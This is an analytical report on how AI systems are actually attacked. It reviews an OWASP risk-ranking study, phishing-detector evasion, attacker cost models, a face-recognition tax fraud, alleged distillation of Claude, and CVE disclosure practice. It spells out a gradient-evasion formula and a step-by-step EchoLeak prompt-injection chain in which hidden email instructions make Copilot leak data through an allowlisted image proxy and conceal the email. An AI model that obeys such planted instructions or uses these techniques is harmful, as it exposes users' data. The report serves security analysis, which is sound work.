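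Lambros has since offered a better explanation. *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), a post on the website of his consultancy, RockCyber, points out that a CVE describes a flaw in a specific version of a product. Prompt injection rarely fits that description. The model is working as designed, but on untrusted text, and there is often no patch to issue and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken. Lambros concludes that the low agreement is partly a measurement artefact. On this account, the ranking would stay low even if nobody defended against the attack.

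The labels may also hide some cases of prompt injection, which is usually a way to achieve something else, such as stealing data or misusing a tool. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP connects the technique to six of the ten categories on its agentic list. The classifier gives each record only one label, so if an injected instruction makes an assistant leak a customer file, it could reasonably choose sensitive information disclosure, which ranks near the top of the incident order. Lambros and Wilson found the same difficulty with hidden context exposure, because attackers often extract a system's hidden instructions to write a better injection. Correcting for recall doesn't solve this, since the human reviewer also had to pick one label per record.

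Both explanations fit the corpus better than the defence effect does, and they call for different remedies. Giving each record several labels would reveal the injections now filed under other headings. If injections seldom get a CVE, only a different kind of source will help.

It's also possible that attackers rarely use prompt injection. The paper doesn't discuss this, and its data can't rule it out, because a low count could also result from companies blocking the attacks or vendors declining to file them. If attackers do rarely use it, the reason may be that criminals have found easier ways to make money.

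### Misinformation and the newer threats

Misinformation ranks higher in the incident records than in the OWASP list. Lambros and Wilson attribute its high incident rank to the deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in the AIAAIC repository. They concede that many of these cases describe harm done with an AI system and involve no weakness in a language model. If someone generates a fake video to deceive voters, for example, no developer of a chatbot application could have prevented it by following the OWASP list.

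OWASP draws a different lesson in the published list. In a passage that Invicti quotes, it warns that when a model's confident output drives a tool call, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action", and adds that this failure appears in the record more often than the voters assumed. The worry is reasonable, but deepfakes are poor evidence for it because the person making one gets exactly the output they wanted. The study itself is more careful and includes a warning that the size of the disagreement doesn't measure how underrated the risk is.

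The authors say that memory poisoning and MCP tool exploitation are too new to have left many public records. (They also say that experts put both in the top five, although their own figures put MCP tools seventh.) Novelty probably explains some of the gap. But MCP software already has CVEs, including one from 2025 for a serious flaw in components that hundreds of thousands of developers use, so some of the missing records may be filed under a broader label such as supply chain. A small number of records also doesn't show whether attackers will soon take up a threat or never will, and whether a framework should list it in the meantime is a separate question.

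### The out-of-scope records

The three models agreed that 2,394 of the 6,639 labelled records, or 36%, belonged to none of the 20 categories. AIAAIC supplied only 342 records, so at least 2,052 of the 2,394 came from the vulnerability databases. Most of them therefore can't be real AI harms, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate, as Lambros and Wilson describe them. They are most likely ordinary flaws in software that mentions machine learning, which the keyword search would have picked up.

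The count for weaponized LLM abuse has the same problem. The paper reports 863 incidents and attributes that number to disinformation, synthetic media and deepfakes. But at least 521 of those records must have come from databases of software flaws, where deepfake stories don't normally appear.

A later passage in the paper seems to contradict the figure of 2,394 records classified as "out of scope". According to that passage, "the 2026 classifier never predicts 'out of scope'" and puts every record into some category, including the roughly 38% of the answer key that belongs in none.

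Both statements can be true if the study used two classifiers, and several details suggest it did. The paper's list of limitations refers to a "base classifier" that assigns every record to a category. The published data include one set of labels for all 6,639 records, each with a confidence and a rationale, and a separate file of three-model votes for the 6,142 records whose text is available. A later test also compares the three models and an ensemble with the classifier behind the 2026 ranking, which would make little sense if that classifier were their combined vote. On this reading, an unnamed base classifier produced the counts behind the incident ranking, and the three models separately voted 2,394 records out of scope. That would be 39% of the records with text, close to the 38% in the answer key.

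If so, the paper explains in detail how three models sorted the records but never identifies the model that produced the ranking. The out-of-scope records also stayed in the category counts. A classifier forced to pick a category might well file an ordinary software bug under weaponized abuse, which would explain the puzzling 863. The correction for precision should remove many of these errors. The paper reports that the order of the categories stays the same after the correction, but acknowledges that the raw counts are too high for the crowded categories.

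### What the robustness test tests

The paper's abstract describes the expert ranking as "robust" despite the weak agreement. The evidence for this comes from a comparison of classifiers. Before running it, Lambros and Wilson decided that a model would win only if it beat the existing classifier's balanced accuracy by a statistically significant margin. Balanced accuracy averages performance across categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The existing classifier scored 0.863. Llama 405B (0.744), Qwen 235B (0.733), DeepSeek V3 (0.711) and Mistral Large (0.691) all scored lower, so none of them won.

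The existing classifier's order of categories had a correlation of 0.918 with the order in the human answer key, where 1 would be an identical order. None of the alternatives improved on this by more than chance could explain.

This is decent evidence that the incident ranking doesn't depend much on which classifier sorts the CVE records. It has no bearing on whether the experts are right, because their ranking came from a survey of 29 people and didn't use the classifier. Changing the classifier should affect the final blended list even less than it affects the incident ranking, because the survey supplies three-quarters of the list's weight.

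It has limits even as a test of classifiers. Three of the four challengers had already voted on the corpus, and the reviewer had seen their votes while writing the answer key. The paper calls all four "frontier" models, but its references date them to 2024 and 2025, so a stronger challenger should have been easy to find by August 2026. More important, every model was given the same records, so if vendors seldom file prompt injection as a CVE, even a perfect classifier would find few cases of it.

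Lambros and Wilson, who ran the test, also have a stake in the result because they lead the OWASP list. The study's interim statistical reviewer was the "ranking author", who may be Lambros. OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI* gives Lambros's employer as Zenity, an agent-security company that also worked with MITRE on ATLAS. In an OWASP press release, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury said that experts and records "agree most clearly" on excessive agency, which had just risen from sixth place to third. But Lambros and Wilson's own example of agreement near the top is sensitive information disclosure. None of this shows that anyone distorted the ranking, and Lambros and Wilson would be unlikely to publish a kappa of 0.20 if they were trying to protect their list.

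The code, labels and full answer key are public, so a second reviewer could judge the same 1,200 records and measure how often two people agree. However, each record has an internal number in place of its CVE or AIAAIC identifier, which prevents outsiders from linking the whole set to the original databases and checking which flaws anyone has exploited.

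## What attackers do against machine learning detectors

Phishing detectors give a better view of attackers' behaviour than vulnerability databases, which record flaws in software. Criminals have to get past these detectors every day, and the companies that run them keep the pages that were hard to classify. When researchers examined such pages from a commercial detector, they found blurred, cropped and stretched logos, but no evidence of the mathematical attacks common in the research literature. Attackers do target models, though, when the attack takes little effort or the reward is large.

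### How gradient-based evasion works

Suppose a detector turns a picture of a web page into a score between 0 and 1, and blocks the page if the score is above 0.85. The picture is a long list of pixel brightnesses. The gradient is a list of the same length, giving the effect on the score of a small change in each pixel. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate it and then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score:

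new image = old image − ε × sign(gradient)

Here ε is the size of the change to each pixel, and "sign" keeps only the direction. In an image of 10,000 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, the score might change by 0.001 per unit of brightness in each pixel. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction would then lower the score by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1. A page that scored 0.9 would now score 0.8 and get through, though a person would see no difference. In real models, the effect of each pixel on the score varies as the image changes, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient each time.

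Attackers who can't see a model's parameters can build a substitute and alter an image to fool it, hoping the image will fool the real model too. They can also search by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an adversary who makes random changes, keeps the best and repeats the process from there. This adversary optimises against the model without computing a gradient, so attackers who don't compute gradients may still be optimising.

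Both approaches can be impractical against a deployed system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons for this in software that detects intruders in network traffic: outsiders can't see the model's gradients, the system isn't built to answer their queries, and the measurements it uses depend on each other, so an attacker can't freely change one on its own.

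### The phishing study

The main evidence on real attackers comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err). They also asked a well-known cybersecurity company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand.

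*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same detector. It compares a page's appearance with stored pages from known brands. The detector treats a page as phishing if it strongly resembles a stored page without being identical to it. If the resemblance is weak, the detector treats the page as harmless, since the page may belong to a brand that isn't stored. Pages in between go to human analysts. A fake PayPal page therefore has to look enough like PayPal to fool a customer, but not enough for the detector to classify it as phishing.

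Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest more closely, and their website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The counts below come from PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS records.

| Trick | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Company name written in another style | 25 |
| Logo blurred | 23 |
| Image cropped | 20 |
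| Company name left out | 16 |
| Graphic logo left out | 13 |
| Graphic logo swapped for another | 12 |
| Logo stretched | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Login obscured | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so if they describe those 100 pages, many pages used more than one trick. None of the tricks requires knowledge of machine learning, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that attackers have known them for decades.

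None of the 100 pages showed evidence of gradient-based optimisation. This finding is useful but weaker than the paper's title suggests. If 270 of the 9,000 pages (3%) were optimised, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The 100 pages also weren't a random sample, because the researchers had first set aside most of the 9,000.

The queue is a more serious problem. If the detector worked as Draganovic and colleagues describe, a page that an attacker had optimised very well would have got a low score and passed as harmless. No analyst would have seen it, so the study could have missed the best attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues say that attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to show it yet. They call the proof a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for something almost impossible to prove.

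It's also unclear how many of the tricks were deliberate. The researchers attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. A logo may be blurry because a criminal was trying to evade detection, or because they copied a small picture and enlarged it. The counts are good evidence of what gets past a detector, but much weaker evidence of what attackers intended.

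### Hints of deliberate tuning

A later, much larger study reports some possible signs of optimisation. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors from the research literature on up to 451,514 real phishing pages, collected between July 2021 and July 2023. They then reviewed 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors.

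For the four detectors that rely on logos, about 60% of the 4,000 misses involved a visible difference, such as a missing logo, a new colour or added text. In many cases the page just had an out-of-date logo, which may not have been deliberate. In the other 40% of misses, the logo looked much like the real one.

Ji and colleagues checked some of these lookalikes and found that most scored a little below the detector's threshold. For a detector called PhishIntention, 27 of 28 scored between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. I don't think this is much evidence for their suggestion that attackers may be adjusting their pages to stay under the limit. A missed page scores below the threshold by definition, and a good copy of a logo should score fairly close to it. The pattern also appeared in several detectors with different thresholds, and criminals had little reason to tune their pages against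 research prototypes.

The study's experiments are more informative because they compare crude changes with gradient attacks on the same detectors. When Ji and colleagues paired genuine pages with lookalike web addresses, a detector called Phishpedia flagged 68% of them. After three standard gradient attacks on the logos, it still flagged 58% to 61%. Changing the case of the lettering cut the detection rate to 36%, blurring the logo cut it to 32%, and removing the logo cut it to 11%. Rotating the logo, however, made hardly any difference, and more customers may notice a missing logo than an invisible alteration. Still, attackers would have little reason to learn gradient methods if simple image edits work better.

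### Getting past the rest of the system

An attack that evades one model can still fail. According to the ATLAS record that PromptRiskDB reproduces, other parts of the phishing detection system caught the pages that the visual model missed. Draganovic and colleagues say that the pages in their sample, from late 2022, did reach users. The samples come from different months, so both accounts could be right, but whether the pages reached users matters a lot to anyone who wants to count them as compromises.

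A phishing page that gets past a detector may still fail to fool the user. Draganovic and colleagues showed such pages to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most participants spotted some of the poorly made pages, but a few well-made ones fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts.

Facebook's spam detection system, another case in the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, has four layers that mix machine learning with simpler methods. The early layers block attacks that need many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which action triggered a block, or whether a model was involved. This makes trial and error much harder than in an experiment where the researcher gets a score after every attempt.

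### The attacker's costs and profits

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that gets them what they want. *SpacePhish* (2022) makes the same assumption, that attackers try to evade a detector only if they expect to gain from it. In simple terms:

expected profit = p × V − C

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth and C is the cost of the attempt. Take an invented example in which a success is worth $10,000:

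| Attack | p | C | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised | 0.3 | $4,000 | 0.3 × $10,000 − $4,000 = −$1,000 |
| Crude | 0.1 | $50 | 0.1 × $10,000 − $50 = $950 |

The optimised attack works three times as often as the crude one but loses money. It would be profitable if the target were worth more than $13,333, and more profitable than the crude attack if the target were worth more than $19,750. The example favours optimisation, since several crude changes worked better than the gradient attacks in the Phishpedia experiment.

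However, the argument for crude attacks holds only if the attacker pays the $4,000 every time. If it is a one-off cost of building a tool, using the tool twice brings an expected $6,000 − $4,000 = $2,000, against $1,900 for two crude attacks, and the gap grows with every further use.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, who says the expense lies in building a tool that produces varied attacks with "no obvious watermarks", rather than in the optimisation. If every page from the tool has the same telltale feature, defenders can block them all after seeing a few.

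Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it sends to the model, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on knowledge of phishing alone. A criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's approach, if the detector allows the extra queries. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending models at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

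### The tax-authority fraud

The face recognition fraud that MITRE values at more than $77 million is an example of an attack with a very large V. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, says that two people in China began the scheme in 2018 and lists the Shanghai tax authority as the operator of the system. Together with PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, it gives roughly these steps:

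1. The pair set up a shell company.
2. They generated a video to pass off as a victim's face.
3. They used a virtual camera app, which feeds a video to other software as if it came from the device's camera, to show it to the face recognition service.
4. The service accepted the video, and they verified themselves in the tax system as the victim.
5. They used that access to send invoices to supposed clients and collect money.

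Only the third and fourth steps involve defeating the model, and only in a loose sense. If the video showed the right person's face, the recognition model matched it correctly. The failure was in the check that a live person was in front of a real camera. AVID files the case under adversarial examples, but these steps did not require the attackers to calculate how to make a model misread an image. A reliable way to detect a fake camera could have stopped the attack, but a better face matcher might not have.

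The $77 million is for the whole scheme, which also needed a company, invoices and a way to collect the money. MITRE describes the sum as losses, while AVID describes it as money fraudulently collected, and the two could differ.

PromptRiskDB lists the case as an example of attackers buying ordinary consumer hardware, so their method seems to have cost much less than they could have justified spending. With $77 million at stake, even a 1% chance of success would have justified spending up to $770,000.

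### Cheap or lucrative attacks on models

Under the formula, attackers should also target models directly when p × V is much larger than C. Jailbreaking takes the least effort. A user needs only an account and some time to try different wordings, and other people can copy a wording that works until the developer blocks it. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer may gain little from it, but it takes so little effort that many people can reasonably try. The users who corrupted Microsoft's Tay also needed only ordinary messages. Attacks on models are not scarce if the term includes these attempts, though the attempts are little evidence of how many people are harmed.

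Copying a commercial model costs more, but can be worth far more. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude, Anthropic's model, without permission:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Some of the abilities targeted |
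| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding and data analysis |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

The exchanges went through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 exchanges each. Most individual prompts would have looked innocent. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their volume, repetition and narrow focus, for example when near-identical requests arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some DeepSeek prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, because such reasoning is useful training material.

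At an assumed five cents per exchange, 16 million exchanges would cost $800,000. That is a lot for a phishing gang but could be a bargain for a company that would otherwise develop the same abilities itself. The attacker is also likely to get something useful, because the model responds as it would to any customer.

Anthropic has the server logs, so its evidence about the queries is probably good. It says it linked each campaign to a company through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, with some support from industry partners. But Anthropic competes with the three companies and argues for US export controls in the same post. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributes the accusation to Anthropic, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Anthropic also can't tell from its logs how much the answers improved the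 rival models, so the attempts are much better documented than Anthropic's loss.

This is strong evidence that organisations query commercial models on a huge scale to imitate them, but it doesn't show that anyone has recovered a model's parameters or architecture, which is what model extraction usually means. A taxonomy that puts both under one heading could easily give the impression that both have been observed.

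### Stolen access

An attacker who only wants to use a model can steal an API credential, such as a secret key, as in LLMjacking. This is easier than getting around the model. With the credential, the attacker's program can send requests to the model, and the account holder pays for them. An attacker may not need a credential if a company has left a model server open to the internet.

MITRE describes another route in case study AML.CS0036. An attacker who already has access to a victim's computer finds a running chatbot application, searches its memory for the token that keeps the user logged in, and uses the token to pose as the user. The attacker can then read past conversations, run up charges or send prompts. MITRE describes much of this as what an attacker "could" do, so the case study is better evidence that the attack is possible than that it has happened. The attacker gets in by ordinary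 token theft, although any malicious prompts sent afterwards would be a model-level attack.

Unauthorised distillation and stolen access can look similar in a log, because both may involve resellers and large volumes of traffic. Anthropic found one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The resellers Anthropic described opened accounts under false pretences, whereas a credential thief uses someone else's account. Better password security would therefore help against credential theft but do little to stop these distillers.

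### Whether crude attacks will last

Crude attacks may be common only because defences are poor. Phishing detectors miss many pages partly because their operators set them to avoid false alarms, which annoy customers. As detectors improve, attackers might have to turn to optimisation, and AI could make that easier by writing the necessary tools.

In the invented example, better defences alone don't produce this switch. If they cut the crude attack's chance of success from 10% to 1%, it still earns $50, while the optimised attack still loses $1,000. An attacker would accept the lower profit, try another crude trick or find an easier target. A fall in the cost of optimisation matters more, because at $1,000 per attempt the optimised attack earns $2,000, far more than the crude one, even if the defences don't change.

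But AI also makes crude attacks cheaper and better. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports on a case study that MITRE published in December 2025. In it, a red team from iProov, a biometrics company, used readily available face-swap tools and a virtual camera to pass an identity check in a test environment. The method closely resembles the one used in the tax fraud, but the fake video is more convincing. iProov's chief scientist told SecurityBrief US that cheap generative AI tools had helped cause an "explosion" in ways to attack identity checks over the previous year. The claim is plausible, though iProov has a commercial interest in it, and it concerns better fakes rather than gradient attacks.

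There is some evidence that well-funded attackers adapt quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This shows that an organisation will make an effort for a valuable target, but it doesn't show that phishing gangs will soon do the same.

There isn't good evidence on whether attackers had generally moved from crude to optimised attacks by 2026. Apruzzese and colleagues studied pages from 2022, and the pages studied by Ji and colleagues end in July 2023, before many of today's AI coding tools existed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeats in 2026 that nobody has concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this and adds no new observations of attackers. Some attacks may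 also have gone undetected. A security company could learn a good deal by repeating the 2022 exercise on this year's queue and on a random sample of the pages that its detector passed as harmless.

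## What vulnerability disclosures and bug bounties show

Researchers who find a flaw in an AI product usually report it privately to the company that makes it, which fixes the flaw and may then publish a description. These disclosures are good evidence that products have the flaws described, because the maker has normally accepted that the flaw exists, but they are weaker evidence of what attackers do. The disclosed flaws in AI products that attackers are known to have used were nearly always ordinary software flaws, such as a missing login check. However, the disclosure system would have trouble recording attacks that used most other kinds of flaw.

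### EchoLeak, from discovery to public record

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. The attack, which they named EchoLeak, goes roughly as follows, according to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*:

1. The attacker sends an email with instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary request to a colleague. This gets it past Microsoft's prompt injection filter.
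2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions.
3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains the sensitive data. Copilot normally removes outside links, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's app tries to load the image automatically. It would block an unknown site, so the address points to a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, and that service passes the request on to the attacker's server.

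Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open or click anything malicious, though they do have to use Copilot. The first two steps exploit the model, while the last two exploit ordinary weaknesses in how an app handles links and images. Fixing either of those weaknesses would have prevented the automatic theft.

Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June, about five months after the report.

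Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in use. They also report that nobody is known to have exploited it in the wild, although "weaponized" makes it sound like a crime. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the attack has been "demonstrated", in MITRE's terms, but no evidence that it has been "realized".

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. One of these also targeted Copilot. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found in February 2024 that a malicious email could make Copilot collect data from an inbox and hide it in a link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. That attack required the user to click the link, so EchoLeak's main advance was that it needed no click.

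### Two severity scores and one missing fact

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 ("high"). The full record, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), shows where they differ. Both gave the flaw 3.9 for ease of exploitation. NVD gave it 3.6 for impact, and 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. Microsoft judged that an attacker could also alter some data, and that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component. This raised the impact to 4.7 and, under the CVSS rules, multiplied the total by 1.08:

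1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

Neither base score reflects whether attackers have used the flaw. Microsoft said they had not, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also entered "none" for exploitation three days after the record appeared.

Microsoft runs Copilot, so it is in the best position to know whether anyone exploited EchoLeak. But a victim would have had little chance of contradicting it, because the attacker used the email to tell Copilot not to mention the email, and a Microsoft service made the final request. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, was also hard for victims to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that OpenAI's servers sent out the stolen data, so the theft might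 not appear in the customer's own logs. A finding of "no known exploitation" of a hosted assistant therefore depends mostly on the provider's word. The finding is probably true for EchoLeak, but outsiders can't easily check it.

### Who decides what gets a CVE

The CVE Program, which MITRE runs with CISA's backing, leaves most of the work to organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities. Many of these are software suppliers, which get the first opportunity to assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. Microsoft, for example, assigned the identifier for EchoLeak. The arrangement is sensible because suppliers know their products best, but it also gives a company the first say on whether its own AI system has a vulnerability.

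The CVE system works best for a flaw that is present in some versions of a program and fixed in the next. EchoLeak's record has a dash instead of a version number, and a tag marking the product as available only as a hosted service. Customers can use the record only to learn that the flaw existed. If Microsoft had fixed the service without telling anyone, there might have been no public record. Nobody knows how many prompt injections AI companies have dealt with in this way.

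AI flaws can also be hard to reproduce, because a model may respond differently to the same input. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in a paper on coordinated disclosure for machine learning, argue that reports about models need to meet a standard of statistical validity that ordinary bug reports don't need to meet. Suppose an injected instruction works one time in twenty. A tester who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing it fail every time, and might reasonably close the report. Confirming a fix is even harder. To be 95% confident that the success rate is now below 1%, a tester needs about 300 failed attempts in a row.

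There is also a dispute about whether some attacks on models involve a vulnerability at all. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that they mostly don't. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA says that a jailbroken model is working as designed, as Lambros says of prompt injection, and that an identifier which only repeats that models can be jailbroken helps nobody fix anything. It applies the same reasoning to model extraction, evasion and training data leaks. It makes an exception for deliberately poisoned models, because the poisoned weights are a particular file that users can identify and delete.

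NVIDIA compares these attacks to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The fault there lies with the application that passed the commands on, not with the database. I think the comparison is only partly right. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the user's text to the database separately from the commands. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, because the model itself doesn't keep the two apart. Microsoft could have limited the damage by blocking the image, but it couldn't have removed the weakness. Still, NVIDIA is right that a separate CVE for each jailbreak would be of little use to the people who patch software.

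The CVE Program has been slow to decide which AI cases deserve an identifier. In January 2025 it reported that its AI working group had surveyed members on the question and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and unsafe model files, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group thought that most issues arise in applications rather than in models, a view close to NVIDIA's. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The programme's large AI forum in July 2026 was instead about flaws that people find with the help of AI.

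Prompt injections get CVEs when they affect a particular product. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists one in the code-hosting service GitLab that let an attacker read a private discussion. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists an August 2026 flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where a crafted prompt could bypass human approval of the agent's code. Both records include the version number of the fix.

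Both also belong to CWE-1427, a weakness class that covers untrusted input in a model's prompt. Microsoft instead filed EchoLeak under CWE-74, a general class for injection flaws, with the title "Information Disclosure" and a summary that mentions "AI command injection". A search for CWE-1427 or the phrase "prompt injection" would therefore miss EchoLeak, perhaps the best-known prompt injection of 2025. Anyone who sorts CVEs by their short descriptions, as in the corpus of 6,639 records behind the OWASP ranking, risks missing such cases too.

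The OWASP study allows only one label per record, which would also be a problem here because Reddy and Gujral link EchoLeak's steps to five of the ten categories in OWASP's 2023 list: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance.

### What advisory counts measure

OWASP's 2026 report on agent security counts the security advisories that agent projects have published. In the figures given by Help Net Security, five projects have the most:

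| Project | Advisories |
| --- | --- |
| n8n (workflow automation) | 57 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

The agents listed here are not necessarily the least secure, because an advisory requires someone to find and report a flaw and a maker willing to publish it. Popular projects attract more researchers. Anyone can inspect the code of an open-source project, and many such projects routinely publish their advisories on GitHub. A rival with no advisories may be very secure, or it may have no users, no researchers examining it or no policy of disclosing flaws. A count per user or per hour of expert review would be more informative, though it would still depend on what makers choose to publish.

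CVE counts also vary by source. Expel, a company that monitors its clients' networks for attacks, tracks 161 CVEs for n8n and 50 for Anthropic's Claude products. Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, has 121 in Expel's count but isn't in OWASP's top five. Expel and OWASP use different records and define products differently, so both counts may be right.

Disclosures of all kinds are rising quickly. Jerry Gamblin, who follows CVE data, calculated an average of 174 new CVEs a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). AI tools that search code for flaws are one likely cause. At the July forum, participants complained of duplicates, false positives and invented flaws, and the security researcher Robert Hansen said that disclosures were growing much faster than the number of flaws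 attackers use. The general view, as summarised by the CVE Program (2026), was that more vulnerabilities don't automatically mean greater risk. Likewise, a jump in advisories for AI products next year could simply mean that better tools had found existing flaws.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. The system classed about 1.57% of them, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI, and most of those were traditional software flaws rather than attacks on models. The system will have made mistakes, but its error rate would have to be very high to reverse that result.

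### The flaws attackers have used

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists flaws when there is evidence that attackers have used them. CISA describes it as the authoritative source on exploitation in the wild. Between May 2025 and early September 2026, CISA added at least eleven flaws in AI products or closely connected software.

| Product | CVE | Type of flaw | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
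| Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | Code injection without a login | May 2025 |
| n8n | CVE-2025-68613 | Remote code execution | March 2026 |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection | March 2026 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42208 | SQL injection | May 2026 |
| Langflow | CVE-2025-34291 | Trusting requests from any website | May 2026 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection | June 2026 |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-55255 | Running another user's workflow | July 2026 |
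| Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection | August 2026 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-59822 | Faulty login check | September 2026 |
| Kestra | CVE-2026-49869 | Command injection | September 2026 |
| Starlette | CVE-2026-48710 | Smuggled web requests | September 2026 |

The Langflow entries come from Expel, The Hacker News (2026), ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026), and two reports by Paganini, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2025) and *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* (2026). The n8n date comes from the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-68613*. The first two entries for LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to many models, come from the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-42208* and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns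 (CVE-2026-42271)*. The September entries come from eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Kestra and Starlette are general tools that many companies use without any AI.

None of the eleven is a prompt injection, a jailbreak or any other model-level attack. Expel traces the Langflow flaws to one kind of failure, in which the program runs code or workflows for its users without properly checking who is asking. Developers made the same mistake long before language models. The attackers' aims are familiar too. eSecurity Planet reports that they have stolen credentials and mined cryptocurrency after breaking into AI gateways and workflow tools.

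An ordinary flaw can still have consequences specific to AI. For example, the faulty login check in LiteLLM could let an attacker with a made-up access token open a session with its MCP servers and reach their tools. A company that runs agents would want to know about this flaw, whichever taxonomy it belongs in.

These entries are a small part of CISA's catalogue. cyber.trackr.live's *Vulnerabilities, cross-linked* counted 135 additions between 1 January and 12 June 2026, and at least four of them (about 3%) are in the table. Like ATLAS's "realized" label, an entry in the catalogue doesn't show how many victims there were.

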